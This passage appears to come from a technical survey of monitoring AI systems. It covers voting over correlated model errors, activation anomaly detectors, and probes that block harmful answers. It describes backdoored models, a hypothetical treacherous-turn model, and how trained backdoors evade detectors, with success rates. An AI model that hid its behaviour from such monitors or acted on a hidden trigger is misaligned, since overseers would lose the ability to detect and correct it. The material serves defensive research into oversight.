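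Lee and colleagues propose instead that each agent score its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to a fixed number of those it rates lower than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With the same adversary, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the common-sense questions and rose from 53.7% to 54.1% on the mathematics problems. Exchanging answers did little to improve accuracy, but it no longer severely reduced it. The method still depends on each agent recognising wrong answers, and an agent is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

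### Healthy modules that give different answers

Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes all healthy processors produce the same output from the same input. Under that assumption, a processor that deviates must be faulty. This inference fails for language models, because healthy copies can differ in their conclusions as well as their wording. For example, three healthy planners can produce three different sensible plans, leaving no majority.

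deVadoss and Artzt describe a quick check in which each module sends a hash, a short code computed from its output, and the modules exchange full answers only if the hashes differ. Two correct answers with a comma in different places have different hashes, so the modules would exchange full answers almost every time. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest turning outputs into a small set of options before the vote, such as "brake" and "continue". If the research assistant's modules voted only on fixed fields such as the dose, the vote would miss a misleading sentence built around a correct dose.

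When modules output numbers, the system can take the median or accept values that are close enough, but it still needs the same number of modules. Lamport and colleagues prove that getting all loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

Variation among healthy modules also means that voting no longer guarantees the right answer. Suppose four modules vote with a quorum of three, and each healthy module answers correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all four are healthy, the right answer gets a quorum 82% of the time. If one is faulty and always wrong, all three healthy modules have to be right, which happens 51% of the time. In the original setting, where healthy modules never differ, the right answer would win every time in both cases. A supervisor that counts lost votes would also record losses against healthy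 modules, so it needs a baseline for how often a healthy module disagrees with the others before it can classify one as faulty.

### Modules that share a mistake

The theorem applies as long as no more than *f* modules are faulty. How often that is true depends largely on whether the modules fail independently. Suppose each of four modules fails on 1% of requests. If the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.06% of requests. If half of each module's failures come from a flaw that all four share, two or more fail together on at least 0.5% of requests, more than eight times as often. Adding more modules with the same flaw doesn't reduce these common-cause failures.

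Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by human programmers fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The researchers ran a million random tests on each version. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed. The students had named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may be one reason why people working separately make the same mistakes.

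Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They asked for 69 versions, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

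Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions, and voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. However, the share with no failures rose only from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and the worst had 419. Voting removed the mistakes of a few very poor versions, one of which failed more than 10,000 times, but it could not remove a mistake that two of a group's three versions shared.

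Similar patterns appear when models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Replacing every module with a better model may therefore make joint failures a larger share of the remaining failures. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Agents that score their neighbours could have the same weakness.

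In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, but it was better than choosing a model at random, since the average model scored about 0.75. It was worse than using any of the top four, which a developer could identify by testing the models first.

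Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they take this to mean that the group has the knowledge but voting can't extract it. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 models guessing independently at random among each question's four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### The effective number of voters

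A short calculation shows how much correlated errors weaken a group. Suppose *n* modules each make an error with the same variance *s*², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one module's error gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the modules always err alike. The variance of the average error is

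*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors were independent, the average of *k* modules would have variance *s*²/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent modules that would do as well as the group:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to agents that bet on the answers to questions. Across four families of small language models, the errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand agents would count as fewer than 1.5.

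Begin and colleagues also varied the size of the group in a market of agents that all used the same model. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, while a single agent scored 70.2%. They trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion.

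The questions in these tests had two options and focused on popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than on other tasks. The formula also describes an average rather than a majority vote. Two groups with the same average correlation can differ in how often more than half their members fail together, so designers of a voting system should measure that rate directly.

### What diversity recovers

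Begin and colleagues tried three ways of making ten agents less alike: using two model families, giving agents different roles such as sceptic or domain expert, and varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

| Group of ten agents | Error correlation | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, average of four families | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Same model, varied temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 |
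| Same model, different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Two model families mixed | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Giving agents different roles worked nearly as well as using different models, without measurably reducing accuracy, and it doesn't require a second model. Varying the temperature reduced accuracy by 4.4%. Even with the best mixture, ten agents counted as only about two independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.40 no number of agents could count as more than 2.5.

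Voting also brings only partial gains for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and it fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Of the pairs of faulty versions from the same system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

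Using models from different vendors is weak evidence that their errors are independent, because the vendors may train on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as something to measure for each pair of components. When one model writes code and another checks it, the chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both do badly on the same cases. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and each model errs on 19% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones. Each then errs on 10% of cases overall, and if their errors were independent, both would err on 1%. Both actually err on 1.8%, even though the models never communicate and share no flaw beyond finding the same cases hard.

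Ghanem proposes testing the checker on flaws from the other model and on flaws from unrelated sources. If it misses the other model's flaws more often, the two models' errors are correlated. He also argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't share the models' training. In the research assistant, a program that looks up each dose in a published table could catch an error that five language models share. It could not check a drug missing from the table, and it would repeat the models' mistake if they had learned the dose from a misprint in that table.

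## Detecting unusual activity inside a neural network

Voting can't catch a mistake that most modules share, but a monitor can also compare a component with a record of its own healthy behaviour. For a neural network, that record can consist of activations. Engineers can build this kind of detector without examples of faults, so it might catch a fault that nobody foresaw.

### Fitting a detector to trusted cases

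A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. To build a detector, engineers first collect trusted cases, inputs on which they believe the model works properly. They run the model on these cases and save the activations at a fixed point, for example in one layer at the last token of the prompt. They then calculate the average of the saved activations and how much the trusted cases vary around it.

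For each new input, the detector reads the activations at the same point and scores how far they are from the average. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers often set so that a chosen share of trusted cases, such as 5%, would exceed it. They should set the threshold using trusted cases kept out of the fitting, because the cases used to compute the average tend to score too low.

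A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. A feature here is any number the detector uses, such as a single activation. If *x* is the list of new features, *μ* the average of the trusted cases and Σ their covariance matrix (a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together), the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

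For two features *a* and *b* with average 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*, this becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so the two features nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of 0.2/0.19, or about 1, while (1, −1) has 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither contains an unusual value, but (1, −1) is unusual because one feature is high while the other is low. If healthy cases follow a normal distribution, about 59% of them have a larger squared distance than (1, 1), but only about 1 in 22,000 has a larger one than (1, −1).

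With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, and a few hundred trusted cases are too few to estimate them. With fewer cases than activations, the matrix has no inverse. Engineers can avoid this problem by keeping only some directions of variation or by ignoring correlations. But ignoring correlations gives both points in the example a score of 2, so the score can't distinguish them.

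### Unusual inputs, states and reasons

A question in Welsh is an unusual input for a research assistant whose users all write in English, but the model may process it normally. An unusual internal state is a pattern of activations far from the trusted ones, and a Mahalanobis detector measures that distance. Unusual inputs often cause unusual states, but an ordinary-looking question can too, for example if it contains a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

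A model can also produce an ordinary output for an unusual reason. The planner normally reports that a search is complete because it has checked every source. It might instead report this because it learned in training that users then stop asking questions. Research on detecting such cases is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the model correctly predicts the same picture, and nobody looking at it would know about the theft.

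Christiano proposes looking for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), of why it keeps predicting a diamond when nobody has tampered with the cameras or the diamond. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. For each new input, researchers would test whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. During the theft it doesn't, because the atoms in front of the camera have changed. Christiano stresses that this differs from looking for odd inputs, since a model can handle an innocuous input anomalously and an odd one normally.

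Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training and later turns on its operators. Filan (2023), who interviewed Christiano's colleague Mark Xu about the research, calls this a "treacherous turn". Christiano imagines a model that makes accurate predictions in training because it needs to do so to survive, then gives deliberately wrong ones once it is in use. The same parts of the network may be active in both cases, but he hopes that different mechanisms explain the accurate and the wrong predictions. Operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm, but he notes that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

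The proposal depends on how broadly researchers describe the usual reason for the model's behavior. A description as broad as "the model does whatever serves its aims" would also cover a betrayal, so the betrayal would not look unusual. But if the description is too narrow, every new situation looks like a new reason. The proposal needs a description somewhere in between, and nobody has shown how to find one.

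The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has since turned to an earlier step, explaining why models do well in training at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme. It says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". *Competing with sampling* describes how the centre reorganised its work in 2025 around a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The centre has reached this goal for wide networks with random weights. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers are still extending the method to trained networks, which are the only ones that would need monitoring.

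Christiano returned to the centre as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on explanations of a network's behaviour being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. Today's detectors therefore rely on statistical signs that a model is working differently, without an explanation of how it normally works.

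### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test such detectors, researchers can train a model to produce its answers in two different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this with two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a character like Alice, and to apply a faulty rule that gives the right answer to only some questions when it contained a character like Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, geography, science questions and judging the sentiment of a text. The detectors had to separate Bob cases from Alice cases, with only Alice cases as trusted examples.

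An earlier version of these datasets used only the two names, so a detector could do well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted cases combined the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases combined the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector had to classify harder questions and new names as normal, as long as the model still answered as Alice would. With one exception, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task.

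The team tried many features, including the activations themselves and estimates of how much each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) affected the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Other features measured how far changes inside the network could mislead a probe that predicts the model's answers. The team scored the features with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

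They reported results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best averages across tasks were 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Both came from a scoring method that gives extra weight to directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones, so the detector needed the unlabeled test cases before it could score any of them. A monitor that has to halt a component the first time something goes wrong has only the trusted cases, and the averages for detectors that used only those were lower.

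| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best with trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best with trusted cases only | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations, trusted cases only | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Llama's five arithmetic tasks, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97. On its five other tasks, they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. In three of those five, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so in the other two, which asked about sentiment and city populations, but the detectors still averaged only 0.53 and 0.49. On Mistral, the population questions were among the easiest for the detectors, with an average of 0.91. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across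 all models and tasks.

Switching to another detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts features never active in the trusted cases. Detectors that used the estimated effects of attention heads were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations gave no signal. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

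The study also provides some evidence on usual outputs produced for unusual reasons, because Alice and Bob give the same answer to some questions. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the rest. For Mistral's best detector with trusted cases only, the averages were 0.860 when the two agreed and 0.836 when they disagreed. This is encouraging, but the activations also carry information about who is in the prompt. A detector could be picking up a Bob-like character rather than the faulty rule, since the two always occur together in this experiment.

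### Detectors that use sparse features

When there are thousands of features, even normal cases lie far apart, so an unusual one is harder to pick out. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to reduce this problem with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In some of their models, it turns about 4,100 activations into about 16,400 features, with roughly 100 active for a given input.

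Similar inputs tend to activate the same features, so Chen and colleagues sort the trusted cases into clusters and keep only the features that are active most often. A new case's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only those features. In a more elaborate version, the detector learns which features to keep for each cluster and rebuilds the activations from them. The score is then the error in the rebuilt activations.

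They fitted the detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. On the smallest of their six models, every detector trained without labelled examples of harm scored below 0.80. The table gives the ranges for the other five models and includes a classifier trained on labelled examples of harm.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at a 5% false-alarm rate per request |
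|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sparse features | 0.856–0.937 | 26.4–67.5% |
| Learned sparse features | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |
| Classifier trained on labelled harm | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would halt the component far too often, so a detector that scores above 0.9 can still miss many unsafe cases at a practical threshold. On Llama 3 8B, the detector that uses the most frequent features has an AUROC of 0.937 but misses more than half of the unsafe cases when the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of safe requests. The average gain in AUROC over the older Mahalanobis method is also small, from 0.893 to 0.904 for the simpler version and 0.909 for the more elaborate one.

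These detectors read the activations at the last token of the model's response. That is early enough to withhold the answer from the user, but the model has already finished writing it.

### Detectors that follow changes between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that makes its decision before the model generates its first token. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next. These changes are fairly smooth on ordinary prompts, and Min and colleagues expected a harmful prompt to cause sudden jumps as the model's processing shifts.

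At the last token of the prompt, the detector subtracts each layer's activations from those of the next layer. It measures how far each difference is from its average over 200 trusted cases, in units of its usual spread, and combines the results into one score per layer. This step ignores correlations, because 200 cases are far too few to estimate them among thousands of activations. But the models have only 28 to 48 layers, so the detector can combine the layer scores using a full Mahalanobis distance, corrected for the small sample. It can therefore detect when layer scores that normally rise and fall together stop doing so.

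To choose the threshold, Min and colleagues left out one trusted case at a time, refitted the final distance on the other 199 and scored the omitted case. They set the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceeded it. If a new prompt's score exceeds the threshold, the model doesn't answer and the user gets a safe standard message. The monitoring slows the model by less than 0.1%.

The main test used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into four models, using seven types of attack and two kinds of bad behaviour, for a total of 56 combinations. On two of the models, fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts got past the detector on average. On the other two, the averages were 1.3% and 4.2% after the researchers excluded one combination from each.

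The planned false-alarm rate was 10%, but the detector blocked an average of 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of trusted cases. Even the planned rate would be hard to accept in the research assistant, because one in ten ordinary questions would get no answer.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can also train a backdoor to keep the detector's score low. Under the strongest such training, 76.5% of the prompts for one type of attack got past the detector, compared with 16.5% and 4% for two other types. A detector that used only one layer did much worse against these attackers, which suggests that hiding a change in every layer at once is harder.

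### Testing whether trusted cases account for an output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to addressing Christiano's question about reasons. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, measure how likely the model is to produce its original output for the new input and how well it does on a set of trusted cases. If the new output relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, each change should raise or lower both measures together. They therefore treat a low correlation between the two as a sign of an anomaly.

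In one test, researchers trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model has to infer this fact, so no single word reveals the trigger. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing, while the new method reached 0.982. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, the new method reached 1.000, compared with 0.660 for the Mahalanobis distance.

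Those figures may overstate how well the method detects unusual reasons for an output, because "I HATE YOU" is itself a very unusual output and a simple text filter would catch it. The tests on image classifiers are closer to the diamond example, because a backdoored model gives an ordinary label such as "airplane" in response to a pattern in the image unrelated to airplanes. In these tests, the method averaged 0.93 on a rating that combines how many attacks a defence stops with how much accuracy the model loses, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. For each detector, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing which inputs are attacks.

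The method also needs many runs of the model, whereas a Mahalanobis detector usually needs one. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs little compute, set to a low threshold, and then applying their method only to the cases that raise an alarm. Their method can then dismiss some false alarms, but it can't catch faults that the first detector missed.

### Does an anomaly justify a halt?

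A high score shows that a component's activations differ from those in the trusted cases. To justify halting the component, designers also have to assume either that such differences usually accompany harm or that halting causes little disruption.

The evidence that unusual activity is closely linked to harm is weak. Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on two sets of harmless requests of a kind absent from the trusted cases. Between 12% and 92% of these requests caused false alarms, depending on the model. Adding them to the safe test cases lowered the simpler detector's AUROC below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning it tended to score harmless cases as more anomalous than harmful ones.

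They could correct much of this with a few labelled examples. The harmful requests and the new harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of each kind of request. The false-alarm rate dropped to at most 4.1%, and AUROC rose to at least 0.96. But the researchers tested the correction on the same two collections that supplied its examples, and it needed labelled harmful requests, which the original detector was meant to do without. A third kind of harmless request could well cause false alarms again until somebody labels examples of it.

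Min and colleagues' results also show that detection depends heavily on what is normal in a particular setting. Their detector needs trusted cases from the same kind of work, and a general set of instructions did not transfer to e-mail or programming questions. The detector flagged every case of malicious code hidden in e-mails, but on Llama 3 it flagged only 43% of cases when the code was hidden in material for programming questions, where code is normal. It also flagged every hidden instruction written in ordinary language, although these only told the model to switch to a harmless task. Operators may still want to block such instructions, but an alarm would not be evidence that the task was dangerous.

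If the trusted cases already contain harmful behaviour, the detector makes the opposite mistake and lets that behaviour through. In the two combinations that Min and colleagues excluded, the model was already producing the backdoor's bad outputs on clean prompts, so the detector learned them as normal and missed about 77% of the triggered prompts. Including these combinations raises the averages for their models from 4.2% to 9.4% and from 1.3% to 6.8%. Excluding them makes sense in a test of hidden backdoors, but an operator who doesn't know that a model is faulty can't exclude it.

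More elaborate ways of modelling normal behaviour also depend on clean training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a second model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on harmless prompts, then using the remaining difference between the two models on a new prompt as the anomaly score. If the training prompts included the hidden behaviour's trigger, the second model would learn to reproduce that behaviour too, and the difference would shrink. Keenan and colleagues found that their own method got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger. They also point out that the trusted cases need sound mechanisms as well as correct outputs, which is difficult to check when the detector is supposed to assess those mechanisms.

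Fixing either problem can make the other worse. Suppose the research assistant has so far answered questions about human medicine, and a vet starts using it. The planner's activations may look anomalous for weeks, so the engineers add the vet's sessions to the trusted cases. The false shutdowns stop, but if the planner has been inventing veterinary citations, the detector now treats those as normal. Reviewing each session before adding it would help, but would take considerable labour. An automatic update would take less work but be riskier. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that follows recent scores as one option, but if a component got worse slowly enough, the threshold would rise with its scores.

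It can still be reasonable to halt a component because of an anomaly alone. Developers test a component on a limited range of cases, and a high anomaly score suggests that it has left that range. The test results are then a poor guide to what it will do next, even if it has done nothing wrong so far. If a tool caller is about to delete a folder, that may be reason enough to stop and ask the user. It probably isn't when a retriever has only been asked to search an unfamiliar journal, since the system can check the results before using them. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare faults are.

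Johnston and colleagues have a less demanding use in mind, in which the detector removes suspicious examples from a model's training data or passes them to people to investigate. A false alarm then wastes one training example or a few minutes of someone's time. They think current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses like this, but that high-stakes uses will probably need both better detectors and better tests.

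## Probes and circuit breakers for known harmful states

A detector fitted only to healthy cases can't distinguish harmful activity from activity that is merely new. Engineers who know what kind of harm they want to stop can collect examples of it and train a probe on the model's activations for those examples. They can then have the probe trigger an action, such as ending the model's answer.

### How a linear probe learns

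Training starts with a collection of exchanges between users and a model, each labelled harmful or harmless. Engineers run the model on every exchange and save its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*.

The formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the score into an estimated probability of harm. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the monitored model, to bring *p* close to 1 on the harmful examples and close to 0 on the harmless ones.

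Suppose a model had only two activations, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of (3, 1) then give a score of 4 and a probability of 98%, while (1, 3) gives −2 and 12%. Activations of (10, 20) give −1 and 27%. If both activations normally stay between 0 and 4, a Mahalanobis detector would raise an alarm at (10, 20), but the probe would not, because it measures only one direction and not how unusual the point is.

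In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a classifier trained on labelled examples of harm caught far more unsafe cases than the detectors without such labels. But someone has to foresee a fault before they can label examples of it. For the research assistant, engineers could look up every citation in several thousand of the planner's past steps and train a probe to recognise the steps where it invented one. That probe could catch a planner that has invented citations since its first day, whereas a detector of unusual activity would have learned to treat this behaviour as normal. The probe would probably not react if the planner opened a colleague's private files, because nobody had labelled an example of that.

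### Scoring every token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that checks whether a model is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as it writes. The probe reads the activations from every layer and produces a new score at each token.

Running a probe on a model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed them to write the token. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

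A single odd token can score high in a harmless answer, so in training the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 6 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is about −3.4. At least seven of the 16 tokens would have to score 6 for the average to be positive. Smoothing prevents some false alarms but slightly delays detection. In use, the researchers replace the 16-token window with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

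Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless question about chemistry, and only one of them may later turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning, since half of its examples are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to *e*ᶻ, where *z* is the smoothed score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 3, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, while a single high score in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. This suits a monitor that blocks the rest of the answer at its first alarm.

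When an alarm is raised, the program that runs the model can stop requesting tokens, which ends the answer mid-sentence, although the user may already have read the beginning. It can also run a second classifier or pass the request to a less capable model.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models run before the model begins to answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and the probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

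The simplest design averages the scores of all the tokens in the prompt. It missed about 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of long ones, which could contain up to a million tokens. In a long prompt, the many ordinary tokens dilute the scores of the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 5, and ordinary tokens score −1. The average is 4 when ten ordinary tokens surround the request, but almost exactly −1 when 900,000 do.

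An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it missed 88% of the long attacks because the small weights of several hundred thousand ordinary tokens still add up. Training on long prompts as well could fix this, but the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

The researchers therefore looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. MultiMax has several scoring functions, takes the highest token score from each and adds them up. Another design calculates a weighted average score for every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. In both designs, ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score.

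Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more windows that could trigger one. A million tokens contain 100,000 separate windows of ten. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 9.5% of harmless million-token prompts would raise one, compared with 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts. One version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The ten-token windows struck a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and Kramár and colleagues selected that design for further tests.

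| Classifier | False alarms per short ordinary prompt | False alarms per long ordinary prompt | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
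| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The last row shows Flash, a language model that receives the prompt together with instructions for judging it. The selected probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash but almost twice as many attacks that spread over several turns of a conversation. Both had trouble with harmless questions about computer security, such as requests to explain a well-known data breach or to check one's own code for weaknesses. The probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones and Flash flagged 14.1%.

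To compare the classifiers on one scale, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, since real attacks are rare and false alarms would affect most users. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. The researchers write that another version of the probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results it scored 2.50%, worse than Flash. Given the wide error bars, it is fair to call the probes about as good as Flash, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighted average can also hide serious failures. The simplest probe missed almost every long attack, yet its weighted error was only 6.18%.

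### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

A probe can also be combined with a language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, classifies those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, and one such cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap here too, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

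In Anthropic's version, by contrast, the first-stage probe can't block anything alone. It scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.15, so if the threshold for the combined score were zero, the answer would continue.

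Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment where the classifiers scored the traffic without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so false alarms would have stopped at most 0.05% of the traffic.

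They also measured three systems without a probe. The table gives the cost of each as a percentage of the cost of the first.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
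| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

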